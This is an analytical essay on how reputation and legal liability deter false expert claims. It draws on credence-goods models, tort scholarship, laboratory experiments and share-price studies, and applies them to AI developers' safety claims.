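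Farid Fata, a cancer doctor in Michigan, gave drugs to more than 500 patients who did not need them, and many learned this only after his arrest in 2013. Fong, Liu and Meng (2018), in *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets*, cite his case as evidence that fraud by experts is common and costly. They use a knee injury to explain how a patient might find out sooner. If the patient has the recommended surgery and the pain goes away, he cannot tell whether rest would have been enough. If he rests instead, a minor injury will heal and expose the false diagnosis, while a serious tear will get worse and show that the doctor was honest.

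In their model, an expert sees a series of customers, each with either a serious or a minor problem. One treatment fixes both, but it is worth its cost only for the serious one. All customers, including those who refuse treatment, publish what happened to them. Suppose an untreated problem costs the customer 10 if it is serious and 2 if it is minor, treatment costs the expert 6 for a serious problem and 5 for a minor one, and one problem in three is serious.

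The expert charges 10, which leaves the customer indifferent between accepting and refusing. If the customer accepts, an unnecessary treatment earns the expert 5. If the customer refuses and suffers a loss of only 2, everyone learns that the expert lied, and he loses all his later business. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected gain from lying equals the expected loss when customers refuse about 42% of the time, and the expert then tells the truth.

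This honesty leaves 42% of the serious problems untreated. With a discount factor of 0.99, customers need to refuse treatment only about 4% of the time, but some must always refuse. If everyone accepted, nobody would test the expert, and he would recommend the treatment to everyone. For an experience good, where customers learn the truth by buying, a patient enough seller can be honest without any such waste.

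Second opinions are a safer test because customers can compare two recommendations without leaving a serious problem untreated. But nobody pays for a second opinion if all experts are honest, so in the competitive version of the model every expert has to lie a little to keep customers checking. Fong and colleagues also find that as the number of experts grows, each has less future business to lose, and eventually the arrangement breaks down.

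A company that ignores a supplier's warning and suffers no harm has some evidence that the warning was false. But a company that rejects an AI model because it doubts the developer's claim that the model is safe learns nothing about whether the claim was true. It could find out by using the model, but if the danger is rare, even that would usually reveal nothing. The nearest equivalent to a second opinion is to have independent testers try to make the model do harm, which helps only if they can find what the developer failed to mention.

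### When the event that reveals the lie also ends the punishment

Some lies may come out only through a disaster so large that nobody can punish the liar afterwards. Let *h* be the chance that an unsafe release, once accepted, causes a disaster that exposes the false report and ruins the developer. At a δ of 0.9, the developer's future is worth 3, so it expects to lose 3*h* by lying. If *h* is 0.01, the expected loss is 0.03, while the gain from lying is 1.

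Neither receivers nor courts can add to this loss, because the developer would lose its future even if everyone forgave it and would have nothing left to pay a fine with. It would lose just as much if it had honestly but mistakenly called the release safe. The 3*h* therefore gives the developer a reason to avoid disasters even without reputation or law, but it is far too small here to prevent the lie.

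Whether reputation and liability still work after a disaster depends on what it destroys. If it only bankrupts the company, a court can still punish the directors, and other firms can refuse to hire them. If the courts stop working, people may remember who lied to them, but nobody can enforce a judgment. If the disaster kills the people who were lied to, nobody is left to remember the lie or enforce a judgment.

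The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in cases of this sort, where compensation would not be feasible. He proposes extra damages after smaller accidents, so that a company is penalized for risking the large one while somebody can still collect. Suppose an unsafe release with a 1% chance of causing the disaster has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first. A penalty of 10 after the smaller accident would then deter the lie. If the smaller accident were only as likely as the disaster, the penalty would have to be 100, which may be more than the company is worth. Weil says that liability probably won't deter enough if the dangers seldom produce near misses.

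The risk of a catastrophe weakens reputation even for ordinary claims. Suppose that in each period there is a chance *d* of a disaster that the developer cannot prevent, because a rival might cause it. The developer's effective δ falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (1 − *d*). If *d* is more than 1/6, the effective δ is below 3/4, and the developer lies even when every lie comes out at once. If lies come out only one time in three, a δ of 0.9 is only just enough to keep the developer honest, so any risk of disaster makes lying the better choice. A developer that sincerely expects the world to change beyond recognition within a few years therefore has little reason to protect its reputation.

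### What files can show and accidents cannot

A penalty can come before a disaster if someone can discover the lie without one. This is possible for a conduct claim, because the sender's own files usually contradict a false one. For example, a developer that says it tested a model for six weeks has dated logs. An auditor who can read the logs can check the claim the day after publication, so the delay is short and *q* depends mainly on whether auditors, courts or employees can access the files.

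A developer may also need other false statements to support a false claim about its conduct. If it has to publish twenty false statements about its tests to make a release look safe, and each has an independent 5% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one does is 64%. That is well above the one in three required at a δ of 0.9. The developer can lower this chance by publishing fewer details, or by not running the tests at all, which leaves no file to find. Checks on files therefore work better where a developer must run certain tests, keep the records and report the results.

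A risk claim has no such file behind it, apart from staff messages about what they really believed. Experience can also test the claim, but only slowly. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 a year. Receivers are 95% sure that this is right, and they think the true chance is 1 in 100 a year if it is wrong.

An accident in the first year is ten times as likely under the second figure (1 in 100) as under the developer's figure (1 in 1,000), so it would reduce the odds in favor of the developer's figure from 19 to 1 to 19 to 10. A year without an accident would raise those odds only slightly, by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.

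| What happens | How sure receivers should be of "1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 95.0% |
| Ten years without an accident | 95.4% |
| A hundred years without an accident | 97.9% |
| An accident in the first year | 65.5% |

Even after the accident, receivers should think that the developer was probably right and had bad luck. The accident is even weaker evidence of a lie, because the developer may have believed a figure that was wrong. If half of the developers whose figures are ten times too low are sincere, the chance that this one lied is about 17%. An accident is stronger evidence against a figure if the likely alternative is much worse. If receivers had thought that the true chance might be 1 in 10, the accident would have cut their confidence in the developer's figure to 16%.

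Quiet years are even weaker evidence, and it would take about 254 of them to shift the odds tenfold in the developer's favour. Twenty-five developers could accumulate that many in about ten years, but only if their risks were independent and all the developers were equally likely to understate their risks.

Punishing every accident removes the need to prove that anyone lied, but the punishment may still be too small to deter lying. Suppose an unsafe release that the developer calls safe has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident in its first year, and a safe one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The lie raises the chance of punishment by 0.009. At a δ of 0.9, losing all future business costs the developer 3 times its gain from lying, so the added risk costs it only about a thirty-seventh of that gain. A fine after every accident would have to be 111 times the gain to deter the lie. Truthful developers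 could bear such a fine, since it would cost them only 0.11 times the gain per release on average, but a developer would need assets of 111 times the gain for the threat to work.

Claims about frequent events are much easier to test. If a developer says that its safeguards fail once in 100 attempts, and outside testers record 12 failures in 400, that result is about 190 times as likely if the true rate is 3 in 100 as it is if the developer's claim is correct. A few days of testing can therefore provide far stronger evidence than two centuries without an accident. Receivers still cannot use these tests to estimate the chance of a disaster with much confidence, because a developer could be right about every rate that testers can measure and still be wrong about a danger that never came up in the tests.

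## Does legal liability strengthen reputation or replace it?

Most companies that make safety claims risk both legal liability and damage to their reputation. When lies are rarely discovered, neither penalty is likely to be enough alone to deter them. Legal liability might only repeat, at greater expense, a punishment that customers already impose, or it might change how well customers can punish lies.

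### The case for leaving it to the market

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that US law should rely less on suits by injured customers against manufacturers. They write about dangerous products in general, but product liability covers failure to warn of a danger, so much of their argument also applies to false assurances.

Polinsky and Shavell mainly argue that only the safety liability adds to what the market already provides should count in its favour. A company whose product hurts people often loses customers at once. Tylenol's share of its market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Sales of Odwalla's juices fell by 90% after bacteria in them killed one person and made others ill, and Audi's car sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves. Studies of small aircraft, cars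 and one vaccine found no measurable gain in safety from liability. The two sides in product liability suits spend, on average, more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch those products closely.

They accept that the market works less well when harm is small, rare, hard to trace, slow to appear or concealed. They also think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as homeowners near a chemical plant that explodes, because strangers aren't customers who can stop buying. A false assurance about a rare danger from an AI model fits both exceptions, so even by their own reasoning the market is poorly suited to preventing it.

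In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply to Polinsky and Shavell that a handful of weak studies cannot show that liability adds nothing. One of the studies Polinsky and Shavell rely on concluded that liability had contributed to most of the improvements in car safety it examined. Goldberg and Zipursky also point out that information about defects reaches the market late. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall.

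Their most important objection is that the market and the courts affect each other. A lawsuit may uncover the story that journalists then report, and the report may bring in regulators and more lawsuits. Market pressure is therefore unlikely to stay the same once the lawsuits stop. This seems right insofar as Polinsky and Shavell's examples all come from a country where customers could sue, so they cannot show how strongly customers would react if they could not.

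### Adding the two penalties

Suppose for now that neither penalty affects the other. A lie earns the developer 1. At a δ of 0.9, it costs 3*q* on average in lost business and *pF* in fines, so the developer is honest if

3*q* + *pF* ≥ 1.

| Chance that customers find out (*q*) | Chance of a fine (*p*) | Fine needed without reputation | Fine needed with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 0 |
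| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 97 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 20 | 8 |

Whenever *q* and *p* are equal, reputation reduces the required fine by 3. That removes the need for a fine if one lie in three is discovered, but makes little difference if only one in a hundred is. Reputation contributes more in the last row, where customers can act on evidence that would not satisfy a court.

A smaller fine does less harm to truthful developers. If a court wrongly fines 3% of them, a fine of 10 costs a truthful developer 0.3 on average, and a fine of 7 costs 0.21.

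The sum overstates the penalty a poor developer faces. If its future business is its only asset, it cannot pay a fine of 7 after losing that business. The fine in the second row works only if the developer would still have 7 left after losing its customers.

### How the law can shorten a boycott

In *Product Liability versus Reputation*, Ganuza, Gomez and Robles (2010) found a different way for legal and reputational penalties to work together. They model a firm that sells to the same buyer in every period. The firm can pay to take care, which makes an accident less likely, but the buyer sees only whether an accident happens. After each accident, she stops buying for *T* periods and then returns.

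Careful firms have accidents too, so the buyer sometimes boycotts a firm that did nothing wrong. If she didn't, the firm would stop taking care. Both sides lose the trade they would have done during the boycott, and in the model this loss is the drawback of relying on reputation. The best arrangement is the shortest boycott that keeps the firm careful.

Suppose the price is 3, care costs 2, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. A careful firm has an accident one period in ten, while a careless firm always has one. Without any law, the buyer boycotts for four periods after an accident. A firm that she currently trusts is worth 7.64, but only 5.01 at the start of a boycott, because it has to wait four periods to get back to 7.64. Care prevents this loss of 2.63 nine times in ten, and the loss would start one period later, so care is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2.63, or 2.13, slightly more than it costs.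 With a boycott of three periods, care would be worth only 1.76, and the firm would not take care.

Now suppose that a court can also make the firm pay 0.8 one period after an accident. This might be a fifth of the harm if few victims sue. If the court made the firm pay for the full harm, liability alone would make this firm careful in nearly every case where care was worth its cost. Under strict liability the firm pays after every accident, and under negligence it pays only if it was careless.

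| Law | Shortest boycott that keeps the firm careful | Value of care at that boycott | Value of care if one period shorter | Share of periods without trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 periods | 2.13 | 1.76 | 29% |
| Strict liability | 3 periods | 2.29 | 1.87 | 23% |
| Negligence | 2 periods | 2.03 | 1.46 | 17% |

A negligence rule shortens the boycott most because only a careless firm pays damages. Under strict liability a careful firm also pays, in one period out of ten, so it gains less from taking care. If the price stays the same, the careful firm is slightly worse off under strict liability than with no law. Courts that confuse careful firms with careless ones weaken the advantage of the negligence rule, and Ganuza and colleagues prove that the boycott must then be longer.

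The law also lets buyers trust less patient firms. In this example, a firm without legal liability stays careful only if δ is at least 0.74, even if the buyer would boycott it forever. Under a negligence rule, 0.66 is enough.

Buyers do better still if they can wait for the verdict before deciding whether to boycott. If courts never made mistakes, buyers could boycott only the firms found careless. The threat of a two-period boycott would keep firms careful, and buyers would never have to carry it out. Real courts make mistakes, but Ganuza and colleagues show that boycotts still do less harm on average when they depend on verdicts. Buyers should forgive a firm that the court clears, unless permanently boycotting only the firms found liable would be too weak a threat to keep firms careful. This requires courts to decide quickly and publish their decisions.

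Less of this applies when the firm is choosing whether to report truthfully. If an honest developer's tests are perfect, its reports never prove false, so receivers never carry out their threat to boycott it and there is no wasteful boycott for the law to shorten. The benefit arises only where honest reports sometimes turn out wrong, as estimates of risk do.

Lies also stay hidden more often than carelessness does in the model, where carelessness always causes an accident. Without legal liability, even a permanent boycott would not keep the firm careful if carelessness caused an accident less than about 52% of the time. A negligence rule lowers that threshold only to 45%, because a court cannot award damages for an accident it does not hear of.

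### Raising damages or punishing for longer

If the two penalties together are too weak, one of them has to be larger. *Reputation and Litigation* (Baker and Choi, 2018) compares the options for a firm that can promise to pay damages and whose customers can stop buying. Both penalties are costly, but they find that raising damages has an advantage.

Suppose that 100 customers receive a bad product and the law awards damages of 10. For forty of them, suing costs less than 10, so they sue. If damages rise to 11, those forty suits cost the firm 40 more but use up no more time or legal fees. Perhaps two more customers now find it worthwhile to sue, which costs the firm another 22 and uses up about 21 in legal costs. The firm's penalty therefore rises by 62, while the waste rises by about 21. Lengthening a boycott lacks this advantage, because in each extra period of lost trade the firm loses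 its profit and the customers lose whatever they would have gained by buying.

The advantage depends on the forty existing suits. If each victim of a false statement loses too little to sue, or nobody can prove the loss, higher damages have little effect until they are high enough to prompt new suits.

### How heavier penalties change the loss of trust

When a company is caught lying, the damage to its reputation depends partly on the legal penalty it risked. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that a company that breaks a rule despite a heavy penalty must be unusually willing to break it, so customers should think worse of it. But a heavy penalty also makes less trustworthy companies obey, so customers should also think a little worse of the companies that kept the rule. The loss of reputation depends on the gap between customers' opinions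 of the two groups, so a heavier penalty can make that loss larger or smaller.

Suppose telling the truth costs a scrupulous developer 3 and an unscrupulous one 6, for example in lost sales. Afterwards, a developer earns 4 if customers know it is scrupulous, 2 if they know it is not, and 3 if they cannot tell.

| Expected fine for a lie | Who tells the truth | Most that a liar loses in later profits | Fine and lost profits together |
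|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | Scrupulous developers | 2 | 4.5 |
| 5.5 | Everybody | 1 | 6.5 |

With no fine, every developer lies, so a customer who catches a lie learns nothing about the developer. With a moderate fine, only unscrupulous developers lie, so a caught lie shows that the developer is unscrupulous. With a heavy fine, even unscrupulous developers tell the truth, so a truthful record no longer distinguishes one developer from another. But Iacobucci finds that if developers differ by degrees, with most near the average, the loss of reputation is greatest when the fine is very low or very high.

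This makes it hard to follow the advice, common among economists, to set a lower fine where customers already punish lying, because lowering the fine changes how much customers punish. But Mungan (2016), in *A generalized model for reputational sanctions*, shows that the loss of reputation never shrinks by enough to cancel out an increase in the legal penalty. In the table, the total keeps rising even when the third column falls. A legislator can therefore still reduce lying by raising the fine.

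Reducing lying may not be the only aim, however. In the middle row, customers learn which developers are scrupulous, and they can use that knowledge in dealings that no court supervises. Iacobucci points out that the fine that deters lying best is usually different from the fine that lets customers learn the most, so a legislator who can set only one fine has to choose between them.

He also uses this reasoning against the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that a state could save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. If customers learn about lies only from convictions, catching fewer liars makes a clean record less informative. Suppose that half of all developers lie. If courts catch 90% of the liars, a developer with a clean record is 91% likely to be honest. If they catch 10%, the likelihood is only 53%.

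In the model of Fluet and Mungan's *Reputational versus Beckerian Sanctions* (2020), a convicted offender loses the difference between how people see offenders and how they see everyone with a clean record. Suppose this loss would be 1 if people were sure that everyone with a clean record was honest. It is then 0.91 when courts catch 90% of liars and 0.53 when they catch 10%. At the higher rate, a fine of 1 gives an expected penalty of 0.9 × 1.91, or 1.72. To match this at the lower rate, when courts catch a ninth as many liars, the fine has to be about 16.7. Fluet and Mungan conclude that rare but enormous penalties are practically never the best policy if punishing people also imposes a loss on society.

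If some people would never commit the offence, the harm is moderate and punishment is very costly, the authorities may do best to name offenders publicly without fining them. This cannot work if everyone offends, because people would then learn nothing about an offender from seeing him named. A regulator's finding that a developer's statement was false could thus be useful without a fine, as long as the public believes that some other developers would not have made such a statement.

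### Facts that come out in court

Customers can also learn things from lawsuits that they would not learn otherwise. Shapira (2016), in *Reputation Through Litigation*, thinks that legal scholars have paid too little attention to this and to how badly reputation works without it. People usually hear quickly that something went wrong but seldom know how it happened, which they need to know to judge whether it will happen again.

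Shapira re-examines Polinsky and Shavell's own examples. A criminal poisoned the Tylenol capsules after they had reached the shops, so customers deserted the manufacturer for something it had not done. Audi's cars were said to accelerate by themselves, but the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Shapira thinks the public was too lenient with Odwalla, which had a reputation for social responsibility and said it could not have foreseen the contamination. Odwalla's sales fell by 90%, however, which might count as lenient only if most customers soon came back.

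Lawsuits are seldom the first source to reveal misconduct. In a study that Shapira cites, the filing of a class action helped reveal financial misconduct in only 73 of 1,099 cases. Lawsuits matter more as a way to check what has already been reported. Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other, and internal emails may show what managers knew and when. In court, lawyers can also question witnesses. A woman who had appeared in a television report on Audi's cars admitted under questioning that she had told the police she mistook one pedal for the other. A federal investigation then cleared the cars, and Audi quoted its findings in full-page newspaper advertisements.

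This kind of evidence can separate an honest mistake from a lie. In an earlier example, one false report of "safe" lowered receivers' confidence in a developer's honesty only from 90% to about 62%, because even an honest developer's tests sometimes missed a defect. If emails showed that the tests had missed the defect, receivers' confidence could return to 90%. If the emails showed that the developer knew about it, receivers could stop trusting the developer altogether. Lawsuits would then protect honest developers as well as expose dishonest ones.

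How much information a lawsuit produces depends on what the plaintiff must prove. Shapira expects negligence suits to produce more information about how an accident happened than strict liability suits, where the court need not examine the firm's conduct. By the same reasoning, a suit for securities fraud should reveal more about what a developer believed than one under Section 11, where investors need not prove that the developer knew its statement was false.

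The prospect of a trial also makes companies more careful about denying accusations, because their own documents may later contradict the denials. Shapira notes that this risk does little to restrain a chief executive close to retirement or a company close to insolvency.

In the running example, this effect increases *q*. Suppose 10% of lies would come out anyway and lawsuits expose another 5%. The developer's expected loss of business rises from 0.3 to 0.45, so at a *p* of 0.1 the fine needed falls from 7 to 5.5.

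Information from lawsuits often reaches the public late or in a distorted form. Verdicts can come years after the public has lost interest, and most people learn about them from journalists, who choose what to report. Shapira cites a 2005 Delaware ruling on Disney's board. The judge sharply criticised six people over an expensive severance package, but all six had left the company or were leaving, and newspapers were soon describing Disney as reformed. Winning in court does not always protect a reputation. The bank Bankers Trust won a series of legal battles but was badly damaged by what they revealed about how it treated its clients.

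### When liability keeps the facts hidden

A company can pay to avoid a damaging trial. Suppose one customer can prove that a developer lied, and would win 0.5 in court. The trial would also make the lie public and cost the developer its future business, worth 3. The developer would therefore pay up to 3.5 for a settlement that binds the customer to silence, and the customer would accept anything above 0.5. If they split the difference, the developer pays 2 and everyone else keeps trusting it.

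The customer does better than he would have in court, so he has a stronger reason to look for evidence. But the lie now costs the developer 2 instead of 3.5. Customers would have to find proof of at least half of such lies to deter them, compared with 29% if every case went to trial. In *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum found that firms able to settle in this way sell less safe products on average than firms committed to openness, and that customers who understand this may buy less.

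Outsiders can learn from a firm's decision to settle. *The Dynamics of Bargaining Postures* (Lee and Liu 2008) models a firm that faces one claimant after another and knows whether it is responsible for the harm. A firm that is not responsible never pays more than it expects to lose in court, so accepting a large demand reveals that a firm is responsible. A responsible firm with a middling reputation therefore refuses large demands and goes to court, which might clear it by mistake. Claimants ask little of a firm with a very good reputation, so it has no need to refuse. A responsible firm with a poor reputation sometimes accepts a large demand.

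Lee and Liu offer this as an explanation for how two drug companies dealt with suits over similar painkillers. Merck fought every case at first. It lost the first, a $253 million verdict, but won most of the others, and in 2007 it settled another 27,000 for $4.85 billion, or about $180,000 each. Pfizer tried to settle before any case reached court. We cannot tell from the model whether either company was to blame, since a firm that believed it had done nothing wrong might have fought in the same way.

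In this model, more accurate courts surprisingly make a liable firm more likely to go to trial. Claimants who expect to win demand more than the firm will pay to settle, and a single mistaken verdict in the firm's favour would greatly improve its reputation. More accurate courts should therefore lead to more trials, which give the public more evidence.

Liability can also keep people from creating evidence. Because a court can order a company to hand over its emails, the company's lawyers have good reason to tell staff not to speculate about dangers in writing, or not to investigate a problem that the company might then be liable for ignoring. Shapira reports the argument that doctors who fear malpractice suits avoid fully reporting their own errors, even unavoidable ones, which makes it harder for patients to judge them.

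This effect can make a developer less honest than it would be with no liability. Suppose that 35% of lies would come out without any law. The developer's expected loss of business from lying is then 1.05, so it tells the truth. Now suppose that the law adds a fine of 5 with a probability of 0.05, and that the developer's lawyers respond with advice that cuts the share of lies that come out to 20%. The expected loss of business falls to 0.6 and the expected fine is 0.25, for a total of 0.85, so the developer lies.

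In general, liability backfires if it makes firms more secretive and the expected fine is smaller than the business they would lose without that secrecy. Requiring firms to run tests and keep records would limit the damage, but it would do less to preserve the doubts that employees now mention only aloud.

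## What do experiments and market data show about the two penalties?

Laboratory experiments can add or remove each penalty while everything else stays the same. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter did this in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011) with 936 students, who bought and sold treatments for real money.

### An experiment with both penalties

Each group had four sellers and four customers and played 16 rounds. In every round a customer needed either a cheap treatment or an expensive one, with equal probability, and only the seller learned which. A treatment that worked was worth 10 points to the customer. The expensive treatment always worked, but the cheap one was worth nothing to a customer who needed the expensive one. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points to supply and the expensive one 6. Sellers set their own prices, and a customer who stayed out of the market earned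 1.6 points for the round.

The most damaging way to cheat was undertreatment, supplying the cheap treatment to a customer who needs the expensive one. It resembles a false report of "safe", because the customer pays on the seller's word that the treatment is good enough. But customers in the experiment found out at the end of the round, when they got nothing for their money, whereas customers who rely on a safety claim often never find out whether it was true.

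Dulleck and colleagues varied four conditions, in all sixteen combinations:

- Under liability, the seller had to supply a treatment that solved the customer's problem.
- With reliable bills, the seller could charge only for the treatment she had actually supplied.
- With reputation, customers could recognise the sellers they had met before.
- With competition, customers saw all four sellers' prices and chose among them. Otherwise the computer paired each customer with a seller at random.

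In the table, undertreatment is the share of customers who needed the expensive treatment but got the cheap one. Trade is how often customers bought, and efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the two sides achieved.

| Reliable bills | Customers can | Undertreatment without liability | Trade without liability | Efficiency without liability | Trade with liability | Efficiency with liability |
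|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Do neither | 53% | 45% | 18% | 82% | 84% |
| No | Recognise sellers | 56% | 63% | 27% | 76% | 72% |
| No | Choose sellers | 73% | 73% | 13% | 99% | 92% |
| No | Do both | 64% | 85% | 14% | 98% | 96% |
| Yes | Do neither | 60% | 50% | 16% | 82% | 81% |
| Yes | Recognise sellers | 38% | 60% | 30% | 76% | 71% |
| Yes | Choose sellers | 53% | 88% | 34% | 98% | 88% |
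| Yes | Do both | 36% | 93% | 46% | 99% | 93% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. Efficiency was at least 71% in every condition with liability and at most 46% in every condition without it. Customers paid slightly more with liability, an average of 7.8 points compared with 7.1 when there was no reputation, competition or reliable billing, but they still earned about twice as much.

Reputation did much less. When customers had no other protection, being able to recognise sellers raised trade from 45% to 63%, but sellers undertreated just as often. These customers earned an average of 0.75 points a round, less than half of what they could have earned by not trading. Reputation reduced overcharging, where a seller supplies the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one, from 88% of the possible occasions to 62%. When bills were reliable, undertreatment also fell if customers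 could recognise sellers, but the fall was statistically significant only when they could also choose among sellers.

Reputation had little chance to work in this design. Everyone knew that the game would end after 16 rounds, so in theory a purely selfish seller had no reason to protect her reputation, just as an opportunist known to have three releases left has none. With random pairing, a customer met each seller only about four times and never heard how she had treated anyone else. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their result with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, who found large effects of reputation in a market where customers always detected cheating. The results may differ because customers in the newer experiment could not tell when a seller had overcharged them.

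Customers punished bad treatment, but not always the seller responsible. In the conditions without liability, reputation or competition, customers bought again in the next round 57% of the time after adequate treatment and 32% of the time after undertreatment. Because these customers could not tell sellers apart, the loss fell on whichever seller they met next.

About a quarter of the sellers who faced neither liability nor reputation still supplied the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

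The experiment cannot show how well real courts would do, because its version of liability was a software rule that removed the option to undertreat, which no court can do. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court often cannot tell whether a treatment worked, since a patient cannot prove that he is still in pain, and that the result may also depend on what the customer did. If customers had instead had to sue for the 10 points they lost, the threat would have deterred sellers, who saved 4 points by undertreating, only if customers won at least 40% of the time. The experiment therefore compares a perfect form of liability with a weak form of reputation, and the gap between them would probably be smaller in a real market.

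The reliable bills also failed, although theory predicted they would work as well as liability. A seller who set her prices 4 points apart would have earned the same from either treatment, so customers could have trusted her choice. The honest mechanics in Frankel and Schwarz's model depend on a similar balance. But sellers with reliable bills and no other constraint set such prices only about 4% of the time. They mostly chose prices closer together, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. Even when both treatments were equally profitable, sellers sold the expensive one to 40% of the customers who needed only the cheap one. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked earning less than their customers and could reduce the difference at no cost to themselves.

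### What share prices lose when misconduct comes out

For real companies, researchers usually estimate the two penalties from share prices. In an event study, they compare the change in a company's share price when news breaks with the change in the whole market, and treat the difference as investors' estimate of what the news will cost the company. They then subtract the legal penalty and any other costs they can measure, and call the remainder the reputational loss.

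Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to the 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. News of a case usually came out in stages over several years, so they added up the losses from each day the company or the authorities made an announcement about it. They had enough data for the full calculation for 384 companies, which lost 38% of their market value on average.

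Some of that fall in share price only corrected a price that had been too high. If a company claims $10 million of assets it doesn't have, and investors value companies in its industry at 1.5 times their assets, its shares are overvalued by $15 million. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction for each company by multiplying the largest amount it wrote off in any one year of the case by the typical ratio of market value to assets in its industry.

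| Part of the loss, all 384 companies | Billions of dollars | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and other payments to the authorities | 5.0 | 3.3% |
| Settlements with shareholders | 8.6 | 5.6% |
| Correction of the inflated price | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Remainder, counted as lost reputation | 101.5 | 66.6% |
| Total | 152.5 | 100% |

The reputational loss is about 7.5 times the legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

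The estimate of lost reputation is what remains after subtracting the other estimates, so it includes any mistakes in them. The most likely mistake is that the correction is too small, because investors who learn that past profits were false may also expect slower growth. But the correction would have to be more than three times as large before the remainder shrank to the size of the legal penalties, which seems unlikely for the sample as a whole. Karpoff and colleagues also count the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls as lost reputation, although a company would bear both even if nobody trusted it less. In other ways the estimate is too low. For example, about half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, and the study could not measure what they lost after that.

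If the remainder is lost trust, it should show up later as lost business. Johnson, Xie and Yi (2014), in *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market*, studied the customers of companies whose financial fraud had come to light and found that customers did leave. This is good evidence that the loss is more than a change of mood among investors, but it does not prove that customers left because they no longer believed the company. Some may have feared that it would soon go bankrupt, as about a third of the companies in the sample of Karpoff and colleagues did.

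British cases allow a cleaner measurement. In the years up to 2011, the Financial Services Authority generally kept its investigations secret until it had decided on a penalty, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. British shareholders also rarely sue. Armour, Mayer and Polo could therefore measure the whole loss around a single announcement in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). They began with 341 notices from the Authority and the London Stock Exchange and kept the 40 that concerned listed companies and had no leaks or other news to distort the result. The amounts below are average percentages of each company's market value.

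| Cases | Change in share price over three days | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.41 |
| 26 that harmed customers or investors | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 2.31 |
| 14 that harmed others | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | None |

Over all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fine, which is the figure Armour and colleagues emphasise, and about five times the fine and compensation combined. The lower figure is the better comparison with the American ratio of 7.5, which also counts money paid to victims. Both studies find that companies caught misleading the people they deal with lose several times as much from lost reputation as from legal penalties.

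The British estimate is less certain because it rests on few cases. When Armour and colleagues added back the cases with leaks and confusing news, for a total of 80, the average fall in share prices shrank from 1.68% to 0.92%, which was significant on one statistical test but not on another. Their results also suggest that the remaining loss was not just profit that companies gave up by ending the misconduct, since activities that clearly raised profits, such as selling unsuitable products, cost companies no more than failures that didn't.

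Across the 40 cases, larger fines were not associated with larger reputational losses, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. In theory, a heavier penalty can either increase or reduce the loss of trust.

### What these ratios leave out

Both studies measure only what companies lost after being caught. Karpoff and colleagues compared the number of enforcement actions with the number of companies that corrected their published accounts, and got a ratio of about 40%. They call any detection rate based on this ratio very rough, and it is probably too high, since a company that corrects its accounts has already revealed the problem. Dyck and colleagues, who make some allowance for frauds that stay hidden, estimate that a third of frauds come to light.

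If the authorities catch one company in three, the average penalty of $3.08 for each inflated dollar, beyond the loss of the dollar itself, becomes an expected penalty of about $1.03, including 12 cents from legal penalties. That would barely deter a company that could keep the whole dollar, for example by selling new shares at the inflated price. Most companies keep much less because they sell only a small part of their shares while the price is too high, so penalties on this scale may well deter them. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the expected penalty would be only 31 cents.

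The companies in these samples also told lies that someone could disprove by checking their accounts against their records. In the Lyon experiment, managers with a reputation to protect mostly kept to deniable lies. Companies that did the same would never appear in a study of enforcement actions, so the large losses in these studies may be weak evidence about the penalties for vague or unverifiable claims.

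The share-price evidence fits Shapira's argument that lawsuits and investigations supply the facts on which customers and investors act. In the British cases, investors learned about the misconduct from the regulator, so without its investigation there would have been no news and presumably no loss of reputation. In the American cases, the first news most often came from the company itself, but the law required many companies to publish their accounts and have them audited. So even if the reputational penalty is five or seven times the legal one, that does not mean reputation could do most of the enforcing without the law.

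### When the victims are strangers

In the British cases, share prices fell when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. They did not fall in the other 14 cases, even though the average fine was higher, at 0.19% of market value compared with 0.13%. Most of the companies in those cases had neglected checks against money laundering, failed to report transactions properly or misused their position in the market.

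The same pattern appears in Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's study of 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000, which the asset manager Mirova summarises in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. Share prices fell by 1.69% on average when a newspaper first reported an allegation, and the companies with the largest fines lost the most. Expected legal costs explained about four-fifths of the loss, and the remaining fifth, attributed to reputation, was not statistically different from zero. Researchers later repeated the analysis with newer cases and again found no significant reputational loss, although legal penalties had become smaller relative to the companies' market value.

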